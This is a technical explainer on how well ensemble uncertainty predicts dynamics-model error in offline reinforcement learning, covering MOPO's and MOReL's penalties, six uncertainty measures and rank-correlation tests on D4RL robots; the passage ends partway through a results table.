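# How well ensemble uncertainty predicts true model error in offline reinforcement learning

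## Learning a policy inside a learned simulator, and why its errors matter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions. At each time step, the program receives a state, a list of numbers describing the situation (for a walking robot, its joint angles and velocities), and picks an action, such as a torque for each motor. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, a single number that scores the step. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy. Its return is the sum of its rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The goal is to find a policy with a high expected return.

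Most reinforcement learning algorithms learn a policy by trial and error, which is slow on a real robot and dangerous with a car or a patient. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed dataset of transitions, each recording a state, an action, the reward and the next state. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) defines the setting as one where the algorithm has no further access to the environment. A cautious algorithm can stay close to the behaviour that produced the data. But logged behaviour is usually mediocre, and the task of interest may differ from the logged one, so *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) argues that an offline algorithm needs some ability to go beyond the states and actions in its data. To do so, it needs to estimate what would happen there.

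### Training in the model, and exploiting it

The estimate comes from a dynamics model, a neural network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and often the reward. Training it is ordinary supervised learning on the logged transitions.

The policy then trains inside the model. In MBPO, the algorithm that Yu and colleagues built on, a rollout starts from a state in the dataset. The policy picks an action, the model predicts what follows, and the process repeats from the predicted state until the rollout is h steps long. The algorithm stores these simulated transitions separately and updates the policy on a mixture of simulated and logged ones. MBPO was designed for online use, but Yu and colleagues found that it clearly beat soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns no model, on two offline tasks.

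The weakness of this approach is that model errors can steer the policy towards actions that fail in the real environment. Hopper, for example, is a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward without falling. Suppose the logged data contain only moderate hops, worth 3 points a step, and never a push at full torque with the body leaning forward. The model still makes a prediction for that push, and it happens to predict that the robot will rise, keep its speed and never come down, earning 6 points a step. Over a 100-step rollout (ignoring the discount), the model gives 300 points for the ordinary gait and 600 for the flight, so training moves the policy towards the flight. In the real environment, the robot falls forward after ten steps, with perhaps 30 points.

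If the model had instead predicted a fall where the robot would really have landed, the policy would have avoided the push and missed an improvement. The two kinds of error therefore have very different consequences, and optimisation favours actions whose returns the model overestimates. A model with a small average error on the logged data can still produce a very poor policy, because the policy encounters a biased sample of the model's errors.

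This is called model exploitation. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) calls a policy "exploitative" when the model significantly overestimates its return compared with the real environment. An online algorithm would recover by trying the push, falling over, and adding the fall to its data. Offline, as Yu and colleagues point out, no new data arrive to correct the mistake. MOPO and MOReL, a method of the same year, therefore penalize the policy for going where the model is uncertain. This works only if the uncertainty estimate rises where the model is wrong. That estimate usually comes from an ensemble.

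### How an ensemble produces an uncertainty

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the standard recipe. Each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for the quantity y that it predicts, and training minimises

log σ² / 2 + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

Predicting a large variance reduces the penalty for a large error, but the logarithm term makes the loss higher if the variance is large when the error is small. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted variance matches the typical squared error at that input. The recipe then repeats the training, five times by default, on the same data with different random starting weights and a different shuffling of the examples. Bootstrapping, an older method that gives each network its own random resample of the data, made results worse in the paper's experiments.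 The paper notes that such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) brought five-member ensembles of this kind to model-based reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, and kept the resampling. MBPO trains seven models from different random starts and uses the five that predict held-out data best. Others copied these numbers, though Lu and colleagues found no stated reason for them.

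To combine M members, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat them as an equal mixture, with mean μ* and variance

σ*² = average of σₘ² + (average of μₘ² − μ*²).

The average of σₘ² is the noise that the members predict, and the bracket is the variance of their means, which measures their disagreement. Suppose five members predict the height of Hopper's torso after an ordinary hop as 1.20, 1.21, 1.19, 1.20 and 1.20 metres. The standard deviation of these means is about 6 millimetres. If they predict 1.2, 1.9, 0.6, 2.4 and 1.4 metres for the full-torque push, the standard deviation is about 61 centimetres.

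We can expect this pattern because, where there are many logged transitions, the training loss pulls every member to nearly the same prediction, whatever its starting weights. Where there are none, the loss doesn't determine the prediction, so it still depends on each member's random starting weights. This is only a tendency of neural networks. The members share their data, architecture and training procedure, so all five can extrapolate in the same direction. The predicted variances σₘ² are even less reliable away from the data, where Chua and colleagues warn that they take arbitrary values.

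### Where errors come from, and which ones disagreement can reveal

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) divides uncertainty in the usual way by comparing three predictors: the best one possible, the best one in the chosen model class, and the one that training produces. Even the best possible predictor makes errors when the environment is random, and this is aleatoric uncertainty. The gap between that predictor and the best model in the class arises because the class cannot fit the truth. The remaining gap, between the best model in the class and the trained model, arises from imperfect learning from limited data.

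Ensemble disagreement mainly reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. It should not reflect randomness in the environment, since with enough data all members would converge on the same mean and noise level. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) splits epistemic uncertainty into a part due to which data were sampled and a part due to randomness in training. An ensemble that varies only the random seed measures only the training part. In the paper's classification experiments the training part was larger, which helps explain why such a crude method works. However, the paper's theory assumes that the model class contains the truth, so it does not cover the case where all the members are wrong together.

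That case is worrying because if all five members put the torso at 2.4 metres after the push, their disagreement is zero but the error is enormous. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show in *Position* how easily something similar arises. They trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left (inputs below 0.4) and runs smoothly with much noise on the right. Regularisation, which favours simple functions to keep a network from memorising its data, made the members too smooth on the left, so their error there was systematic even though their disagreement stayed low. A large network could in principle represent such a curve, so the error came from the training procedure rather than from a limit on the functions the network can represent. For neural dynamics models, this shared bias is probably a bigger concern than such a limit. It may plausibly occur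 when Hopper's foot strikes the ground, because the motion changes abruptly there and networks tend to learn smooth functions.

The bias does affect the variance that each member learns, which, as Jiménez and colleagues explain, absorbs the squared error of the member's mean as well as the true noise. The simulated robots in the standard benchmark have deterministic dynamics, as Lu and colleagues note, so any variance the members predict near the data must come from misfit. The output labelled "aleatoric" may therefore flag errors that disagreement between members misses. On a real machine with noisy dynamics, this variance would combine misfit and noise. Adding it to the disagreement is also not guaranteed to capture the bias. *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026), a study of wind power forecasting, writes the bias as a separate term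 and concludes that a misspecified model can be unreliable without showing high uncertainty.

### The D4RL datasets

Nearly all measurements of ensemble uncertainty use D4RL, a collection of tasks that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Each task pairs a fixed dataset with the simulator that produced it, which someone with a truly offline problem would not have. Researchers can use the simulator to score a finished policy exactly. They can also set it to any state, apply an action and compare the true next state with the model's prediction to measure the model's error.

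*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes the three robots considered here. HalfCheetah has two legs and must run as fast as possible in a flat, two-dimensional world, Hopper has one leg and must hop forward without falling, and Walker2d walks forward on two legs. Each robot has five datasets, which differ in the policy that generated the data.

| Dataset | What produced it | Steps (Hopper) |
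|---|---|---|
| random | a policy with random, untrained weights | 1,000,000 |
| medium | a policy trained with SAC and stopped early | 1,000,000 |
| medium-replay, or "mixed" | everything the medium policy's training run recorded until it reached that level | 200,920 |
| medium-expert | equal parts medium and expert data | 2,000,000 |
| expert | a fully trained SAC policy | 1,000,000 |

*Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the medium policy achieves about a third of the expert's performance. The datasets also differ in variety. A medium-replay set contains stumbles from many partly trained policies, while an expert set repeats one good gait and may contain almost no falls for a model to learn from.

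Each score is 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return). Uniformly random actions score about 0, the reference SAC expert scores about 100, and a better policy scores above 100.

The datasets exist in several versions, and papers on these robots use both v0 and v2. Lu and colleagues used v0 and say that v2 contains better-performing data. The versions also differ in size. Fu and colleagues list 200,920 steps for Hopper medium-replay and 100,930 for Walker2d medium-replay, while *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) lists 402,000 and 302,000 for v2. A difference between a v0 score and a v2 score can therefore come from the dataset as well as the method. For example, Lu and colleagues list MOReL's v2 score of 95.4 on Hopper medium in the same row as MOPO's v0 score of 28.0.

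D4RL remains the default benchmark, according to *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), although it depends on software that is no longer maintained. The paper's new locomotion datasets are not a direct replacement, because their reference experts are stronger, by a factor of 1.49 on Walker2d, and a score of 100 therefore represents a higher return than in D4RL.

### Two questions to ask of an uncertainty measure

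An uncertainty measure can be tested on whether it ranks errors correctly, so that the transitions it marks as most uncertain are the ones where the model is most wrong. It can also be tested on scale, so that an uncertainty of two centimetres goes with errors of about two centimetres. A measure can rank errors correctly and still get their size wrong. Both properties are separate from predictive accuracy, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that a network can predict well but estimate its own reliability poorly.

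Suppose an ensemble predicts the height of Hopper's torso for five transitions, with these invented results:

| Transition | Uncertainty (one standard deviation, cm) | Actual error (cm) | Error within the uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| B | 2 | 3 | no |
| C | 3 | 2 | yes |
| D | 4 | 8 | no |
| E | 5 | 9 | no |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, replaces each number with its rank and measures how well the two rankings match. When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a transition's two ranks and n is the number of transitions. Only B and C have swapped places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

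Pearson's linear correlation, r, works on the numbers themselves and asks how closely the points follow a straight line. Here it is 0.92.

Coverage is the share of errors that fall within the stated uncertainty, here two out of five, or 40%. If the errors followed a Gaussian distribution of the stated width, about 68% would fall within one standard deviation. This ensemble looks overconfident, but five points are too few to be sure. The 68% figure applies to a single predicted number, such as a height, and would be different for a distance across many state variables.

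Dividing every uncertainty by ten reduces coverage to zero, and multiplying by ten raises it to 100%, but neither changes ρ or r. A high value of either correlation is therefore no evidence that the uncertainties are the right size. Lu and colleagues consider this insensitivity to scale an advantage, since methods such as MOPO multiply the uncertainty by a weight λ anyway. They trust ρ more because outliers and the shape of the distribution hardly affect it, and they report r for what it shows about shape.

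All three statistics can also give little sign of a disastrous error. If the error at E grows from 9 to 90 centimetres, enough for the model to simulate flight rather than a stumble, Pearson's r falls to 0.75. Spearman's ρ stays at 0.9 because E already had the largest error, and coverage stays at 40% because E was already outside its range.

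## From model error to a reward penalty: what the theory asks for and what is computed

MOPO subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty measure from every simulated reward. Yu and colleagues derived this rule from a bound on how far a policy's return in a learned model can exceed its return in the real environment. The derivation requires the uncertainty to be at least as large as the model's error for every state and action, so ranking errors well or matching their average size is not enough. No measure used in practice is guaranteed to meet this requirement.

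### The bound behind the penalty

Write η(π) for the expected return of a policy π in the real environment and η_model(π) for its expected return in the learned model, with the same reward function in both. The proof starts with a telescoping lemma, which substitutes the model for the environment one step at a time. Let Wⱼ be the expected return when the model produces the first j transitions and the real environment produces all the later ones. W₀ is then the real return, and Wⱼ approaches the model return as j grows, so

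η_model(π) − η(π) = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂) + …

Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ differ in a single transition. Everything before it happens in the model in both cases, and everything after it happens in the real environment, so all that matters is how good the next state is. If V(s) is the return that the policy would really earn from state s onwards, the effect of changing that one transition is

G(s, a) = (average V of the model's next states) − (average V of the real next states).

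Suppose the model predicts that Hopper's full-torque push leaves the robot high and upright, a state from which it would really go on to earn 200 points. In fact the push leaves it toppling, with 30 points to come. G is then 170 for that push. Adding up these effects with their discounts gives an exact identity:

η_model(π) − η(π) = γ × Σₜ γᵗ E[G(sₜ, aₜ)],

where the expectation runs over the states and actions that π visits inside the model. This is both useful and awkward. It is useful because the algorithm can generate those states at will. But Pan, He and colleagues (2020), in *Trust the Model When It Is Confident*, who derived a similar bound for online learning, note that observed data cannot be used to estimate the error there. Earlier bounds averaged the error over real states that an older policy had visited, where there were data to check against.

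G cannot be computed because V depends on the unknown environment. Yu and colleagues therefore replace G with its absolute value |G|, and then with an upper bound on |G| that depends only on the dynamics. Taking the absolute value already makes the bound more cautious than is needed to prevent model exploitation. A policy exploits the model only where G is positive, but the penalty also counts errors that make the model too pessimistic.

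One of the two main ways to bound |G| assumes only that no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value. Then |V| is at most r_max/(1 − γ), which is 100 r_max at γ = 0.99, and |G| is at most a constant times the total variation distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The MOPO paper gives the constant as r_max/(1 − γ). Under this definition of total variation, the constant should be twice that when rewards can be negative, as in the bound of Pan and colleagues.

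This version is useless for the simulated robots in D4RL, although Yu and colleagues prefer it for its mild assumption. The robots' dynamics are deterministic, so the environment puts all its probability on one next state, and a Gaussian model assigns that exact point a probability of zero. The total variation is therefore 1 for every transition, however small the model's error. At γ = 0.99 the penalty would be 198 r_max on every step, although the reward is at most r_max, and the resulting lower bound on the return would be below the worst possible return.

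The other version uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. When the model and the environment each give a single next state, this is the distance between the two states, which is model error in the ordinary sense. Lu and colleagues use this to justify measuring error as a squared distance in their tests. This version assumes that V changes by at most L points per unit of distance, which Yu and colleagues call generally impossible to verify. For Hopper, L may be very large, because a centimetre of extra lean can make the robot fall instead of recovering.

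Either way, |G(s, a)| ≤ c × d(s, a), where d is the chosen distance and c the matching constant. Yu and colleagues call a function u an admissible error estimator if

u(s, a) ≥ d(s, a) for all states s and actions a.

Given such a u, we set λ = γc and train the policy on the penalised reward r − λu. Then η_pen(π) ≤ η(π) for every policy π, where η_pen(π) is the return in the model under the penalised reward and η(π) is the real return. A policy that scores well in the penalised model must therefore do at least as well in reality.

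Let ε_u(π) be the total discounted uncertainty that π meets in the model, Σₜ γᵗ E[u(sₜ, aₜ)]. The main theorem states that the policy π̂ with the highest penalised return satisfies

η(π̂) ≥ sup over π of [η(π) − 2λε_u(π)].

The proof takes one line. For any policy π,

η(π̂) ≥ η_pen(π̂) ≥ η_pen(π) = η_model(π) − λε_u(π) ≥ η(π) − 2λε_u(π).

The first step uses the floor, and the second holds because π̂ maximises the penalised return. The equality is the definition of the penalty. The last step uses the bound again because the model may underestimate π's return. If a policy has a true return of 100 and a total penalty of 5, the learned policy's true return is at least 90.

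The model should predict well in the states the behaviour policy visits, because the logged data come from that policy. The behaviour policy's ε_u should therefore be small, and MOPO should do about as well as the behaviour policy or better. MOPO can match the best possible policy only if the model is accurate in the states that policy visits. The trade-off between risk and return needs no separate setting, because the theorem's inequality holds for all policies at once.

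All of this depends on admissibility, which the proof uses twice. The assumption is safer in the last step, where u must cover the error along the path of a comparison policy, which could be the familiar behaviour policy. In the first step, u must cover the error along the path of π̂, which the optimiser has selected for high penalised return, so model exploitation can return wherever u is too small. An uncertainty estimate that covers the error on 99% of logged transitions could therefore fail on most of the transitions that π̂ visits.

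### What MOPO computes instead

The practical algorithm uses

u(s, a) = maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖_F,

where Σᵢ is the spread that the i-th model predicts for the next state and reward. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F combines the spreads of all the state variables into one number, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. (The formula as printed takes the norm of a covariance matrix, although the text calls the result a standard deviation.) Yu and colleagues say plainly that this estimator lacks theoretical guarantees. They chose the maximum over models to be conservative, although the average did equally well in a small test on one task, with returns of 4,166 against 4,141.

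Yu and colleagues also replace the theoretical λ with one the user sets. Since u may be too small or too large, the user should raise λ where u underestimates the error and lower it where u overestimates it, but someone with only offline data doesn't know which is the case. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) illustrates the effect of λ with a four-legged robot. Without a penalty, the policy earned more reward in the model and visited more uncertain states. A higher λ reduced the reward in the model and narrowed the gap between it and the reward on simulated dynamics.

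At each step of a rollout, MOPO picks one of the models at random, draws the next state and reward from its Gaussian, and subtracts λu from the reward. The penalty depends only on the state and action, so it is the same whichever model is picked. SAC then trains on batches in which 95% of the transitions come from these rollouts and 5% are logged transitions without a penalty. Because the policy maximises a sum of rewards, it learns to avoid both uncertain actions and actions that lead to uncertain states later.

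A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published MOPO, objected that u measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. Offline learning needs a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which depends on whether the data cover a situation. The spread each model predicts is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty and should be zero in deterministic test environments. If MOPO still outperforms the same algorithm without a penalty, the reviewer argued, either something other than the theory is helping or the benchmarks are a poor test. The reviewer also called the bound very loose, with λ far above r_max, and still saw a weak link between theory and experiments after the authors replied. Another reviewer wrote of a "vast chasm" between the two. According to NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), the reviewers were nevertheless all positive about the paper overall.

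The objection is right about the theory, but the measure may still be informative because the predicted variance also reflects misfit near the data. MOPO also samples next states from the predicted Gaussian. In a deterministic environment, even a model whose mean is exactly right therefore simulates next states that are wrong by about 0.8σ on average in each variable, and the penalty includes this error. The harder problem is that the predicted spread is arbitrary far from the data.

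*A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (2023) tested the reviewer's point on a simulated ant whose control is split between several agents. It replaced its own epistemic penalty with MOPO's and searched the same weights as MOPO, 1 and 5. The epistemic penalty did significantly better in all but one comparison, where the difference was not significant. However, the test used only one dataset, and Yu and colleagues had found their own measure about equal to ensemble disagreement on two D4RL datasets and better on two tasks that required new behaviour.

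Later work often describes MOPO's computation imprecisely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically epistemic and based on ensemble disagreement, which does not match the formula above. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the maximum standard deviation, but attributes it to both MOPO and MOReL, although MOReL uses a different measure. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that previous work has interpreted the penalty as aleatoric, epistemic, or both. A claim that "ensemble uncertainty" works or fails is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula it refers to.

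MOPO's first author, Yu, moved away from the approach the following year. *COMBO*, by Yu, Kumar and colleagues, describes uncertainty estimation with deep networks as potentially "difficult and unreliable" and avoids it.

### Ending the rollout instead: MOReL's threshold

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the total variation distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions is guaranteed to be at most α. Any unknown pair sends the simulated robot to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. Known pairs keep their ordinary reward, with no deduction for uncertainty.

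MOReL's theorem sets κ = R_max, the largest possible reward. The return in this pessimistic model can then exceed the real return by at most 2γR_max α/(1 − γ)², plus a term for errors in the distribution of starting states. At γ = 0.99 the first term is 19,800 R_max α. All returns lie between −100 R_max and 100 R_max, so two returns can never differ by more than 200 R_max, and the bound is uninformative once α is above about 0.01. The bound is therefore useful only if the model is nearly perfect in the region treated as known. MOReL's theory also has the same problem as MOPO's with total variation in deterministic environments.

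The working algorithm again replaces the guarantee with a computation. It trains four models and counts a state-action pair as unknown if the largest distance between any two of their predictions exceeds a threshold. The threshold, like λ, is tunable.

The results fit the idea that pessimism prevents exploitation. When Kidambi and colleagues trained policies in the model with no safeguard, performance in the real environment on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d could fall quickly after a few hundred steps of policy improvement. With MOReL, real performance rose almost steadily, and the return in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded the real return. But it is unclear how much of this is due to the method as described, because Lu and colleagues report that Kidambi and colleagues' code has no HALT state, uses a different halting penalty from the paper's, and sets a minimum of four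 steps per trajectory that the paper doesn't mention.

The two designs treat a brief risk differently. Suppose that Hopper earns 3 points a step over a 100-step rollout and that one step has an uncertainty of 2. With λ = 5, MOPO deducts 10 points from 300, and the policy may well still take the risky step if it leads to a better gait. If 2 is above MOReL's threshold, the rollout ends in HALT and the policy learns to avoid the step. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in letting the policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. However, MOReL does not penalize a hundred steps just below the threshold, even if their errors add up to a fall. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a milder variant that ends the rollout with a reward of zero. This deters a robot that earns positive rewards, but it could make termination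 attractive where rewards are mostly negative.

MOReL only needs the uncertainty measure to separate good predictions from bad ones at a single threshold, whereas MOPO uses the size of every value. For example, squaring every uncertainty and MOReL's threshold would leave the same state-action pairs classed as unknown.

The online method of Pan and colleagues relaxes the requirement further. It ranks each batch of simulated transitions by uncertainty and keeps a fixed share with the lowest values, so for this step it needs only a measure that correlates positively with the error. However, it keeps the same number of transitions even from a batch in which all the predictions are bad. It also subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the rewards of the transitions it keeps, and this penalty depends on the size of the uncertainty as well as its ranking.

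### Six measures applied to the same predictions

Lu and colleagues compared six measures, all computed from the means μᵢ and spreads σᵢ of the same ensemble. MOPO uses the "max aleatoric" measure, and MOReL uses the "max pairwise difference". The ensemble variance is computed with the mixture formula of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, and the ensemble standard deviation is its square root.

The other two measures compare whole probability distributions. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models*, extended MOPO to camera images by learning a compressed state and penalising disagreement between the models' predictions of it. Their measure is the variance of the log-likelihoods that all the models assign to a next state s′ drawn from one of them. Pan and colleagues' leave-one-out measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence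 of one randomly chosen model from a single Gaussian that summarises all the others. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows with the squared distance between their means, divided by the variance of the second.

Suppose three models predict a single number. In case 1 their means are 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. In case 2 all three predict 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the true value is 2.0.

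| Measure | Formula | Case 1: models disagree | Case 2: models agree and are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max aleatoric | maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ‖_F (here the largest σᵢ) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Max pairwise difference | maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ensemble variance | average of σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | square root of the ensemble variance | 0.47 | 0.1 |
| Log-likelihood variance | variance over i of log pᵢ(s′) | 3.6, 7.8 or 408 | 0 |
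| Leave-one-out KL | KL(pᵢ ‖ the others combined) | 1.4, 1.9 or 21 | 0 |

In case 1, the squared standard deviations average 0.037. The means average 1.4 and have a variance of 0.187. The ensemble variance is the sum of the average squared standard deviation and the variance of the means, which is 0.223, and its square root is 0.47.

The last two measures depend on a random draw, so the table gives one value for each model that might be picked, taking s′ at the centre of that model's prediction. Both measures are enormous when the third model is picked, because the other two are so confident that they assign almost no probability to a value of 2.0. This makes some sense because the third model disagrees with the other two, but if it is the one that is right, the largest penalty falls on the only accurate prediction. The values also depend heavily on the predicted variances, which may help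 explain why both measures track the real error poorly in the tests by Lu and colleagues.

In case 2 the error is 1.0, and no measure exceeds 0.1. A seventh formula wouldn't help, because the models' outputs would be the same if the true value were 1.0 and they were all correct. Any function of those outputs must give both situations the same uncertainty. Establishing admissibility therefore requires some assumption about the environment, or about how the models extrapolate, in addition to the ensemble's outputs.

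### Ensemble size and the shape of the penalty

Adding models changes some of these measures even when the quality of the predictions stays the same. A maximum, for example, can rise but not fall as the ensemble grows. If a fourth model in case 1 predicts 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.6, the max aleatoric measure doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, while the ensemble standard deviation rises only from 0.47 to 0.51.

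The pairwise difference has a similar problem. It tends to grow with the number of models, because four models form 6 pairs and fifteen form 105. If the models' means scatter around a common value like draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation s, the largest difference between two of them is about 2.1s on average with four models, 2.7s with seven and 3.5s with fifteen. It rises by 69% from four models to fifteen, while the standard deviation of the same means rises by 19% (from 0.80s to 0.95s).

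Lu and colleagues found that in ensembles trained on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two maximum-based measures and the leave-one-out KL were unstable as the number of models changed, while the ensemble variance and standard deviation were much steadier. A λ that suits seven models may therefore be too strong for fifteen, even with the same data and measure. MOPO draws next states from its five best models but computes the penalty from all seven, so a poor model that never produces a transition can still set the penalty.

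The measures also differ in the shape of their distributions, which Lu and colleagues describe by skew and kurtosis. Skew is how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis is how far it is prone to rare, extreme values. In the convention they use, a Gaussian scores 0 on both. On Hopper transitions from policies that were exploiting the model, they found:

| Measure (seven models, Hopper) | Skew | Kurtosis |
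|---|---|---|
| Max aleatoric | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Max pairwise difference | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Leave-one-out KL | 4.0 | 28.1 |
| Ensemble variance | 4.5 | 25.4 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 14.4 | 251.7 |

MOPO multiplies every uncertainty estimate by the same λ, so the relative sizes of the estimates matter as well as their order. Suppose three transitions have ensemble standard deviations of 0.1, 1 and 3. With λ = 5, their penalties are 0.5, 5 and 15. If we penalise the variance instead, the penalties are 0.05, 5 and 45. The order is unchanged, but the smallest penalty is a tenth as large and the largest is three times as large. No choice of λ can turn one set of penalties into the other. The standard deviation matches the theory more naturally, since the Wasserstein bound is proportional to a distance and a variance is in squared units.

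Neither shape is always better in practice. When Lu and colleagues tuned each method, penalising the variance never achieved high performance on Hopper but gave significant gains on HalfCheetah. They conclude that shape may matter as much as calibration. The shape also changes with the number of models, most of all for the max aleatoric measure, so changing that number can affect both which transitions are heavily penalised and how strong the penalties are overall.

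### When the penalty has the wrong size

Suppose policy A earns 100 points in the model with a total model error of 1, while policy B earns 120 with a total error of 10. Each unit of error can lower the real score by up to 5 points from the model's score. In reality, A would then earn at least 95 points, but B could earn as little as 70.

| | Return in the model | Total error | Penalised return, correct u, λ = 5 | u five times too small, λ = 5 | u five times too small, λ = 25 |
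|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 1 | 95 | 99 | 95 |
| Policy B | 120 | 10 | 70 | 110 | 70 |

With a correct u, training selects A. If u is five times too small, the uncertainties are 0.2 for A and 2 for B, and training selects B because its penalized score is 110 and A's is 99. This happens even though u still ranks the two policies correctly. Raising λ from 5 to 25 restores the correct penalties, so training selects A again.

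Overestimating the uncertainty can also lead to a worse policy. Suppose policy C earns 110 points in the model with an error of 2, so that its true return is at least 100 and it is the best choice of the three. If u is five times too large and λ stays at 5, C's penalised return is 60 and A's is 75, so training chooses A over C.

In both cases a different λ would help, because u is wrong by the same factor everywhere. The right λ will vary between tasks because, as *UNIQ* (2026) notes, the scale of ensemble disagreement depends on the task. That paper therefore rescales the disagreement by conformal calibration, which sets the width of an uncertainty range from errors on held-out data.

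Rescaling u by a single factor fails when the factor by which u underestimates the error varies, for instance when it grows with rollout length. Suppose u is correct for A but ten times too small for B, because B visits states where the models make the same mistake. Both policies then have a recorded uncertainty of 1, and B stays 20 points ahead whatever λ is. If u is twenty times too small for B, its recorded uncertainty is 0.5, and raising λ widens B's lead.

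## How well the measures put errors in order

On the simulated robots in D4RL, the better uncertainty measures put model errors in roughly the right order. Their rank correlations with the true error are mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, far better than chance, but they still put many errors in the wrong order. The most detailed evidence comes from two tests that Lu and colleagues ran on HalfCheetah and Hopper.

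### The Transfer and True Model-Based tests

In the "Transfer" test, Lu and colleagues trained an ensemble on one D4RL dataset and tested it on the other datasets for the same robot. For example, an ensemble trained on Hopper's medium data had to predict the next states in data collected by a random policy. The logged next states provide the correct answers, so the test doesn't require running the simulator. The test data are unfamiliar to the ensemble, but they contain only states that the robot actually reached under some policy. The test therefore doesn't cover the states that a policy can reach when training inside a learned model but that no robot would ever reach.

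The "True Model-Based" test covers those states. Lu and colleagues trained policies inside the model for 500 iterations, from four random starts and with no uncertainty penalty. They kept the five policies whose returns in the model most exceeded their returns in the real environment. They then generated rollouts in the model with these policies and recorded every uncertainty measure at every step. They loaded each imagined state and action into MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind the benchmark, and compared the true next state with the predicted one.

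Each comparison starts from the imagined state, so it measures the error of a single prediction, not how far the rollout has already drifted from reality. This is the right quantity for MOPO's penalty, because the gap between model return and real return is a sum of single-step effects along the path the policy takes in the model.

With this design, the policies might all find the same high-return region of the model, making thousands of transitions nearly identical. Lu and colleagues used several starting seeds to avoid this. They checked the result on a model trained on Hopper's medium-replay data by drawing a two-dimensional map of 10,000 logged and 10,000 imagined transitions. Some imagined transitions overlapped with the logged data and others lay where data were sparse. Overall, they were about as varied as the logged ones.

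### What counts as an error

Both tests measure model error as the mean squared difference between the predicted and the true next state. This is valid in a deterministic environment, where each state and action has one correct outcome, so any difference from it is a mistake. In a random environment, even a perfect model would miss most individual outcomes, and the squared difference would mix noise with mistakes. Squaring doesn't change the order of the errors, so it doesn't affect ρ, but it does affect r because it makes large errors larger relative to small ones.

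The squared difference is only a proxy for the harm an error does. It gives an error in a joint's velocity the same weight as a numerically equal error in the body's lean, even if only the lean error would make Hopper fall. Lu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect on return is linearly related to squared error, which is one of their reasons for trusting ρ more than r. But the largest squared errors may not be the most harmful ones, so a measure that ranks squared errors well may rank harm less well.

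The replay in MuJoCo also needed two adjustments. First, the simulator requires the distance the robot has travelled, which the D4RL data leave out and the models don't predict. Lu and colleagues set this distance to zero and found that it made no difference to the dynamics, as expected on flat, uniform ground. Second, the simulator could process almost any combination of state and action but failed on extremely large values, so they clipped the imagined states to the range from −10 to 10. Where clipping changes a state, the simulator starts from a different state than the model did, so part of the measured error comes from the clipping.

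### The correlations

The table gives the correlations of each measure with squared error, averaged over all the datasets from random to expert.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, Transfer (ρ / r) | Hopper, Transfer (ρ / r) | HalfCheetah, True Model-Based (ρ / r) | Hopper, True Model-Based (ρ / r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.79 / 0.55 |
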